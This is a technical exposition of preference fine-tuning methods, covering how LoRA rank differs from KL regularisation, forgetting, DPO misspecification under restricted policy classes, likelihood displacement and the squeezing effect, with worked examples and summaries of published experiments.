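Rank and KL divergence measure different things, so a small adapter is not a second KL penalty. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, write LoRA as ordinary fine-tuning under the condition $\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W) \le r$, where $\Delta W$ is the change to a weight matrix. This condition limits the number of independent directions in the change but not its size, since multiplying $\Delta W$ by 1,000 leaves its rank the same.

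A rank-1 change can greatly change a model's output. Suppose it acts on the last matrix, which turns the model's internal vector $x$ into a score for every token. Let $\Delta W = s\,u\,v^\top$, where $u$ has a 1 for one token and 0 elsewhere, and suppose $v^\top x = 1$. The change then adds $s$ to that token's score and multiplies its odds by $e^s$. With $s = 10$, a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.957. The KL divergence at that position is 6.4, about 170 times the per-token average in the BA-DPO check.

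Adapters usually leave the last matrix alone, but an adapter in a late feed-forward layer can have a similar effect by pushing $x$ in the direction that raises the token's score. The change can be selective, because it does nothing for inputs with $v^\top x = 0$. Conversely, adding a billionth to every diagonal entry of a square matrix is a full-rank change that barely affects the output.

The rank limits the variety of changes an adapter can make. At rank 1, it can shift each matrix's output along only one line, though by a different amount for each input. Llama 3 8B has 224 adapted matrices when LoRA covers all the linear layers, and their effects combine through the network, so even rank 1 permits complicated changes in behaviour. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the point at which β makes the gradients fade. In the BA-DPO check, LoRA ended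 no closer to the reference model than full fine-tuning did when the two were matched on behaviour.

### Forgetting and the structure of the weight changes

Many developers also choose LoRA because they expect it to preserve more of a model's earlier abilities. There is good evidence for this in supervised training. He and colleagues cite work on instruction tuning in which LoRA changed the probabilities of fewer tokens than full fine-tuning did, mostly at points such as the start of a sentence. They also cite two studies in which LoRA caused less forgetting.

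*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman and colleagues, reports two effects that are hard to separate, which is the main difficulty in interpreting results on forgetting. An adapter that has learned less of the new task would be expected to forget less of the old ones, as would a full fine-tuning run stopped early. A fair comparison therefore has to hold performance on the new task constant. The BA-DPO check comes close to doing this for DPO, and its nearly equal KL divergences give no sign that LoRA changed the model less. But it measured divergence on text from prompts similar to the training data, which is weak evidence about whether the model kept unrelated abilities such as coding.

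Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 parts, each with a direction, called a singular vector, and a strength. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that weight matrices trained with LoRA had strong new directions that did not resemble any in the original matrix. They call these intruder dimensions. For example, if the strongest part of a matrix has strength 10 and an adapter adds a part of strength 20 in an unrelated direction, the added part becomes the strongest in the result. Full fine-tuning did not produce intruder dimensions, and it tends to spread its changes more widely. According to Biderman and colleagues, capturing 90% of the variation in a full update takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

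When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strength of the intruder dimensions after training, the model became significantly better at predicting pretraining text and lost very little performance on the new task. So although LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning overall, most of what it forgot was due to these few dimensions. This is compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's finding of equal training performance, since two models can do equally well on the target task and still differ elsewhere.

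The difference matters most when a model is trained in several rounds. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments on sequences of tasks, LoRA models accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to perform worse. A common DPO pipeline also works in sequence, training one adapter for SFT, merging it into the model, and then training a second for DPO. Preference training may add weaker intruder dimensions than SFT because it usually makes smaller changes, but that is a guess. Developers who chain adapters should test abilities that none of the training data covers, since neither the DPO loss nor the KL divergence on prompts similar to those in training would reveal the damage.

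## When a restricted set of policies breaks the link to RLHF

A network cannot represent every distribution over responses, and a LoRA adapter restricts it further. The policies that the trainable parameters can express form the policy class. If the optimal policy lies outside this class, RLHF and DPO can arrive at different policies within it.

### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* analyzes what DPO finds in that case. Every policy has an implicit reward, so a policy class has a set of implicit rewards, $\mathcal{R}$. An unrestricted class can represent every reward, up to a constant for each prompt, but a restricted class can represent only some. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

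Suppose a dataset has $n_{ij}$ comparisons of responses $i$ and $j$, and people prefer $i$ with probability $p_{ij}$. A reward $r$ predicts the probability $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. The average DPO loss on the pair equals the entropy of people's choices, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. DPO therefore solves

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

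The paper describes this as a projection of the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts $n_{ij}$ make no difference. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the more frequent pair has more influence on the result.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) avoids the problem by assuming that the optimal policy belongs to a simple log-linear class, which reduces DPO to logistic regression.

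### Three responses and one parameter

The paper's example has one prompt, three responses and one trainable number, $\theta$. The policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference has $\theta = 0$, so it gives each response a probability of 1/3. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer response 2 to response 1 in 73% of comparisons, response 1 to response 3 in 73%, and response 2 to response 3 in 88%.

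Raising $\theta$ makes response 1 more likely relative to response 3, but it also makes response 2, the best one, less likely. The policy cannot favour both over response 3 at the same time. Its implicit reward differences are $2\beta\theta$ for response 1 over 2, $\beta\theta$ for 1 over 3 and $-\beta\theta$ for 2 over 3. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2\beta\theta) - 0.27\big] + n_{13}\big[\sigma(\beta\theta) - 0.73\big] - n_{23}\big[\sigma(-\beta\theta) - 0.88\big] = 0$$

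The table gives the solutions for three mixtures of pairs at β = 1. The last column is the KL-penalised objective $J$.

| Policy | $\theta$ | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| DPO, $n_{12}, n_{13}, n_{23}$ = 5, 50, 5 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.844 |
| DPO, 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.109 |
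| DPO, 5, 5, 50 | −1.32 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.55 | 1.145 |
| Best $\theta$ for $J$ | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.154 |
| Optimum without the restriction | – | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.309 |

The three DPO rows have the same rewards and preference probabilities and differ only in their pair counts. When most pairs compare responses 1 and 3, DPO makes the best response less likely, favours the second-best and lowers the average reward below the reference's. When most pairs compare responses 2 and 3, DPO moves further from the reference than maximising $J$ would.

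RLHF with an accurate reward model would choose the best $\theta$ for $J$ regardless of the mixture. It also could not lower the average reward below the reference's, because the reference is available with zero penalty, and RLHF would choose another policy only if it raised the average reward by at least its penalty.

Changing β does not correct the error, because DPO's solution for $\theta$ is a fixed number divided by β. With the first mixture and β = 0.1, $\theta$ is 4.0 and the best response's probability falls to 0.0003, whereas the policy that maximizes $J$ gives that response almost all the probability.

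The paper proves that this reversal can happen with unlimited, correctly generated preferences and an exact optimiser. The reference model also covers all three responses equally, so good coverage does not prevent it. The reversal is more severe than likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely but the margin still grows. In the reversal, the better of two responses becomes less likely and the worse one becomes more likely.

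Pair frequencies can also matter when the policy class is unrestricted. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that under the Bradley-Terry model, the solution can be independent of how developers sample pairs, but that this independence is fragile. In the earlier example, where people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 73% of the time each, DPO with an unrestricted policy learns a reward gap between A and C of about 1 if comparisons of A and C dominate, 1.37 if all pairs are equally common, and about 2 if the other two pairs dominate.

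### The solution near the reference

When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and the two methods are easier to compare. A small change in the parameters then changes each log-probability in proportion to its gradient, $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, evaluated at the reference. The implicit rewards that the policy can represent form a flat surface. In the example, this surface is the line of rewards $(c, -c, 0)$.

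RLHF's best parameter change is approximately

$$\theta^* - \theta_{\text{ref}} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\, F^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)\, s(y)\big], \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[s(y)\, s(y)^\top\big]$$

which is a step of the natural policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. In the example, the average on the right is −1/3 and $F$ is 2/3, so the change is $-0.5/\beta$. At β = 10 this gives −0.050, close to the exact −0.053. At β = 1 it gives −0.5, only half the exact value, so the approximation is poor at the values of β that developers normally use.

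The formula weights responses by their probability under the reference, whereas DPO weights pairs by their frequency in the data. The two weightings agree if developers draw both responses of each pair independently from the reference. If the reward differences are also small, the logistic function is nearly linear over the relevant range and the two local solutions coincide. On average, such sampling would produce the equal mixture in the table, whose solution of −0.43 is fairly close to −0.5. The harmful mixture has ten times as many comparisons of one pair as of either other pair, which sampling from the uniform reference would be very unlikely to produce. A public dataset with responses from other models might well contain such imbalances.

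### AuxDPO and its measured effect

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset $\delta$ for each response in the dataset. If $m$ is the ordinary margin, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

The offsets have to satisfy $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta(y)\, s(y)] = 0$. This condition lets them absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, without changing RLHF's local solution. In the example, the true reward splits into two parts:

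$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0)$$

The policy can express the first part, and the offsets account for the second. All three preference probabilities then fit exactly, so the pair counts no longer matter. AuxDPO reaches $\theta = -0.5$ with both mixtures tested in the paper. This value solves the approximate problem, but its $J$ of 1.121 at β = 1 is below the best possible 1.154.

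The team compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a variant that penalises lowering the probability of chosen responses, on language models. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The team trained the model on either general preferences or pairs built from MMLU-Pro questions outside the test split.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
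|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

The gains are substantial, but they may not come from correcting misspecification. The condition on the offsets has one equation per trainable parameter and one unknown per training response. Language models usually have far more parameters than there are training responses, as the paper notes. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the condition, which makes AuxDPO the same as DPO. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero, so it probably violates the condition whenever it has any effect. The offsets can also fit part of a preference without changing the policy, which reduces that pair's influence on training and might improve results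 by itself. AuxDPO used up to 82 GiB of memory per GPU, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

These results come from full fine-tuning. LoRA appears only in a supplementary test on the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, with rank-4 adapters on the attention matrices of the last layer only. On Qwen3 0.6B, this gives about 41,000 trainable parameters, compared with 1.1 million for TRL's bare LoRA configuration. The team reports that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in this restricted setting. The test changed the adapters' location as well as the parameter count, so it is weak evidence about an ordinary adapter on all layers.

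### A reference that outweighs the reward

Yang and colleagues identify another way in which DPO can disappoint, and it does not require a restricted policy class. The RLHF optimum can itself favour a rejected response if the reference does so strongly enough. In their view, DPO implicitly assumes that this never happens, which requires the reference's log-probability gap on every pair to satisfy

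$$g_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The undesirable solution space, as Yang and colleagues call it, is the set of policies that improve on the reference's gap but still favour the rejected response. Training may stop there because the gradient weight shrinks before the ranking is right, as in the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues describe.

The proof that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the inequality fails relies on the DPO loss falling as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. But the proof gives each pair a single fixed label, and with one label the loss falls this way for every pair, including those that satisfy the inequality. The difference therefore comes from having one label per pair, the problem that motivated IPO, and it disappears if the data contain both labels in their true proportions.

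Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the inequality for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The right-hand correction (the reward gap divided by β) averages only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with that reward gap would prefer the chosen response just 50.5% of the time. If they preferred it 90% of the time, the correction would be 22 and the violation rate would be about 28%, assuming that the reference model's gaps are roughly normally distributed. With the same 90% preference at β = 0.01, the violation rate would be close to zero.

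Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a reward for ranking the training pairs correctly, which leads to the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta m - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The subtracted term keeps the gradient weight high for longer. It would be unusable with whole-response probabilities, since a log-probability of −139 makes $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ about $10^{60}$ and every weight would stay at 1. A workable version has to rescale the probabilities. For instance, with a typical per-token probability of 0.5, the reported $\gamma$ of 0.25 gives a term of 1 and a starting weight of 0.73.

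On Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO scored 26.6 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 32.6 on Arena-Hard, while DPO scored 25.1 and 28.9. The DPO baseline looks weak, because Gorbatovski and colleagues list a DPO score of 40.3 on AlpacaEval 2 for the same starting model, though the training data may differ.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and used the resulting model as both the starting policy and the reference. DPO then scored between 15.5 and 17.2, and CPO between 24.3 and 27.6. CPO is clearly more robust here, but the experiment does not separate the effect of a bad reference from the effect of a bad starting policy. A second version of the remedy, which imposes the correct ranking as a strict constraint, has no experimental results yet.

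### Reward models are restricted too

The comparison so far gives RLHF an accurate reward model, which it rarely has. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods on the true KL-penalised objective with unlimited data, allowing either model to be too limited:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
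|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class lacks the optimum | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

In the bottom-right case, the methods tie if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy class. In the three-response example, a reward model restricted to scores of the form $(c, -c, 0)$ would learn $c = 0.40$ from the harmful mixture. Reinforcement learning at β = 1 would then return the same policy as DPO, with the same fall in average reward. RLHF avoids that fall only if its reward model is less restricted than the policy.

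Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy chooses tokens one at a time, so at each token it has to account for how the reference would probably continue. They also construct a two-token task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, a suitable reward model's error shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. They cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in a real reward model. At 5% of 4,096 features, the second expression is about 2.4 times the first, ignoring unknown constants.

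The experiments used GPT-2-large, with a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen and RLHF was given the true reward. Online DPO did better when the whole policy was trained but the reward model was weak. These results agree with the theory, but they are limited evidence because they come from three random seeds on a 774-million-parameter model. The paper also proves that online DPO cannot always make up for a restricted policy class, even with a specially designed way of sampling pairs.

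RLHF's advantage within a restricted class of policies does not guarantee a good policy either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to cases in which no autoregressive model can reproduce the outputs of a standard language model that pass a simple pass-or-fail filter. In such cases, the best available policy may differ greatly from the ideal one.

### What this means for LoRA

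Lowering the rank shrinks the policy class, since a higher-rank adapter can express every change that a lower-rank one can. With unlimited data, the lowest achievable DPO loss thus stays the same or rises as the rank falls. Policy quality does not necessarily fall with the rank. In the three-response example, a model with no trainable parameters keeps a $J$ of 1.000, training one parameter on the harmful mixture lowers $J$ to 0.844, and an unrestricted policy reaches 1.309.

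In a new LoRA adapter, the matrix $B$ starts at zero, so small changes to $A$ have no first-order effect. The rewards that the adapter can express near the reference therefore depend on the random starting values of $A$. During training $A$ also changes, and at β = 0.1 or below the policy may move well outside the region where the local analysis is accurate.

The number of parameters also gives little reason to expect conflicts among the training pairs. The example has one parameter for two independent reward differences. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of Llama 3 8B has about 22 million parameters in its $B$ matrices alone, while a dataset of 60,000 pairs has only one margin per pair. If the pairs' gradients are linearly independent, a small change to $B$ can raise or lower each margin independently. The restriction is more likely to matter for new responses, which share the same parameters,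 and in short runs, where frequent pairs have more influence before training ends.

Neither theory predicts how large the effect will be at a given rank. The few DPO experiments that varied rank between 4 and 64 found little difference, but they did not vary the mixture of pairs. A more direct test would be to train adapters of several ranks on two datasets that contain the same pairs in different proportions. If a low rank makes misspecification worse, the policies trained on the two datasets should differ more at low ranks than at high ones.

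## Why the preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. In the earlier pair, the reference model's log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen response and −38 for the rejected one. If training moves the policy's log-probabilities to −45 and −60, the log-ratios are −5 and −22, and the margin is 17. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.17, although the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely.

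Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and define it as a decrease in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training lowers the loss.

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. This amount is tiny, because the two responses together have a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-17}$ under the reference model. But the policy can lower the chosen response's log-probability to −45 only by changing its predictions for individual tokens. If the chosen response has 40 tokens, each becomes about 12% less likely on average, and other tokens at those positions become more likely. These changes also affect other responses, and displacement does harm if the responses that become more likely are worse.

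### How similar responses pull each other down

Each DPO step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, but both pushes change the same weights. Let $v_w$ and $v_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step of gradient descent on the pair, the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

$$\lVert v_w \rVert^2 - v_w \cdot v_l$$

The first term comes from raising the chosen response's log-probability, and the second is a side effect of lowering the rejected one's. With $v_w = (1, 0)$ and $v_l = (2, 1)$, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected one's by 3, so the margin still grows by 2. The chosen response can become less likely in such a step only if the rejected response's gradient points in a similar direction and is longer.

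Razin and colleagues trace this overlap to the model's internal representations. Before each token, a language model computes a hidden vector $h$ from the text so far. Its output matrix has a row $W_z$ for every token $z$, and the token's score is $W_z \cdot h$. If both responses are single tokens, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$. The score of any other token $z$ then changes by an amount proportional to

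$$W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

This product can be large for a token with the opposite meaning to the chosen one. Suppose the rows are $(-1, 1)$ for "No", $(-2, 0)$ for "Never" and $(1, 1)$ for "Yes", and the policy is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The direction is $(1, 1)$, so one unit of movement leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2 and raises "Yes" by 2. Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 become 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. The margin has grown by 2, as the loss requires, but the probability that "No" lost has gone to "Yes".

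In this example, the direction of movement is at right angles to the vector for "No". Real models can come close to this. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma 2B, Razin and colleagues found that the direction had a component of 3.14 at right angles to the chosen token's vector and only 0.16 along it.

### The single-token experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They ran one epoch of SFT with one-word answers, then 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt at β = 0.1. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose. The table gives the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps.

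| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in the chosen token | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
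| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on interference between many training examples or tokens, or on the SFT stage. But displacement also occurred in training with one prompt and one token per answer, where interference cannot be the cause. It also occurred in base models that had skipped SFT, and with the IPO loss.

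However, the shifts to opposite meanings were often brief. In OLMo's runs where "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, a lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and by step 100 two spellings of "no" had together gained 0.84. In Llama's runs where "Sure" was preferred to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" ended 0.86 higher than it started, so the fall in the table happened partway through training. These experiments show that DPO can make the opposite answer more likely, but not that this increase usually lasts until the end of training.

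### A score for risky pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is the earlier gradient expression with its sign reversed and summed hidden vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. The score is an approximation because its derivation sets many coefficients to 1. On average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets the team checked.

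The team scored pairs from UltraFeedback and trained OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B separately on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. In every model, training on groups with higher scores produced larger falls in the likelihood of the chosen responses, while training on groups with low scores raised it. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their last hidden vectors, did not predict which groups would make the chosen responses less likely.

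Part of the score's success may come from length. Hidden vectors of different responses usually point in similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. One of Llama's highest-scoring pairs has 210 tokens in the chosen response and 425 in the rejected one. One of its lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token response with no recipe. Length wasn't one of the two rival measures, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of similar content.

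### Training to refuse that lowered refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and sampled two responses to each from the model itself. They preferred refusals to responses that complied, and used a reward model to break ties. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. For example, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training.

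For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, much like "No" and "Never" in the smaller experiment. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs in which both responses complied. The team then compared three alternatives. The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability over each training set.

| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate |
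|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the likelihood term |
| DPO on human-labelled refusals against compliant responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The team filtered with a length-corrected version of the score. The filtered runs still had severe displacement by the definition above, yet they raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did. A drop in the chosen responses' log-probability is therefore a warning sign but does not measure harm. In the filtered runs, most of the lost probability likely went to other refusals.

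### The squeezing effect

Similarity between responses is one route to displacement. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another, which depends on how unlikely the rejected response already is. They call it the squeezing effect. A language model turns token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a gradient step with respect to the scores pushes down only token $l$, the score of each token $z$ changes by

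$$s\,\big(\pi(z) - \mathbf{1}[z = l]\big)$$

where $s$ is the step size and the bracketed indicator is 1 for token $l$ and 0 for the others. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. The table shows a step with $s = 1$ on a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
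| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Token D has a probability of only 0.01, but pushing it down raises A's probability by 0.10, most of which comes from B and C. If B were the first word of a good response, that response would become less likely even though training never penalised it. If training pushed down the likely token A instead of D, A's lost probability would spread over the other tokens.

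Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple softmax classifier that pushing one token's probability down always raises the probability of the most likely remaining token, an effect called squeezing. DPO also pushes the chosen response up. Where the two responses share all the preceding text, the downward push adds $s\,\pi(z)$ to the score of every token $z$, which causes squeezing, but the upward push subtracts the same amount. Squeezing can therefore begin only after the responses diverge, when the two pushes act on different contexts.

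Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and various other texts. None of the tracked responses became more likely during DPO. They also added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response, and this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. By comparison, the log-probability of the chosen response itself had risen from −130 to −90 during SFT.

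The policy had thus come to assign much more probability to its most likely outputs, whatever they were. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. This run lasted eight epochs, but most DPO runs last one to three, so they should show a weaker effect.

The gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, which limits squeezing, but it may not shrink fast enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that squeezing intensifies late in DPO training, when the rejected responses are already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, similarly attributes the problem to "easy negatives", pairs whose loss is already small but whose rejected response still produces a large, noisy gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances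 Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves steeply. To counter this, it uses an existing optimisation method that penalises such curvature.

### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. They suspect that benign displacement is common in general chat training, where DPO has often improved benchmark scores. The chosen response is only the better of two samples, so a good policy may give more probability to better responses.

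Some displacement is also a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the chosen responses are distributed like samples from the reference, as they roughly are after SFT on those same responses. Their average log-ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

so any change to the policy, good or bad, lowers the average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument of this kind, whose proponents conclude that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. That goes too far. If annotators pick the better of two reference samples, the chosen responses are a selected group, and a policy can raise them all. Razin and colleagues' low-scoring groups of pairs did show rises.

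The probability lost by the chosen response does not necessarily go to its paraphrases. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, paraphrases of the chosen response fell in probability faster than the response itself, though more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected response. Logged rewards can reveal that chosen responses are becoming less likely, but finding out what replaces them requires looking at generated text.

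### Filtering pairs

Removing similar pairs needs no change to the loss, and computing the CHES score takes only one forward pass over the dataset. The main drawback is that filtering discards data. In the refusal experiment, filtering worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate fell again when it kept more.

The 5% subset had about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, while the full dataset filled about 12 batches, so the filtered runs had far less training. That could explain why they avoided the fall in refusals, but not why refusals rose. The human-labelled pairs suggest that collecting pairs whose responses clearly differ in the respect that matters would be less wasteful than filtering.

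*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against discarding similar pairs, since they may still contain useful information. Its method searches for small weight changes that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of applying a margin loss to these pairs.

### Holding up the chosen response

A more common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss:

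$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the earlier example with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, the log-probability of the chosen response now changes in proportion to $\lambda - \beta w$, where $w$ is the gradient weight. At the start of training $w = 0.5$, so with β = 0.1 any $\lambda$ above 0.05 raises it. As the margin grows, $w$ shrinks and the added term dominates, so training gradually approaches SFT on the chosen responses, which is a drawback if those responses are mediocre. The best coefficient also varies by model. In the refusal experiment it was 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama.

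Keeping the chosen responses likely doesn't necessarily protect other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5 4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using LoRA, length-normalised DPO and a likelihood term with $\lambda = 0.5$. Over eight runs, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed close to zero, and at least 96% of the margin came from pushing rejected responses down. By the end, the average token in a rejected response was about a million times less likely relative to the reference. Yuan tested the models on three tasks with exact answers:

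| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change in correct answer's log-probability, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choosing one of five labels for a query | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The preference pairs included tool calls but no examples resembling the other two tasks. On the labelling task, the policy at one stage invented labels in about 20% of its answers. Later it invented fewer labels but more often chose a valid label that was wrong for the input. This damage would not have shown up in the chosen rewards. Yuan ran no comparison without the likelihood term, so we can't tell from the study whether the term reduced the damage, increased it or had no effect.

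DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the policy only if the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[m - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

In the opening example, the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 5, so with $\lambda = 5$ the penalty is 25. The number in square brackets becomes −8 and the loss is 1.17, higher than before training. But the penalty is zero for a policy that keeps the chosen response at −40 and lowers the rejected one to −60, so DPO-Positive still allows the strong downward pushes that cause squeezing.

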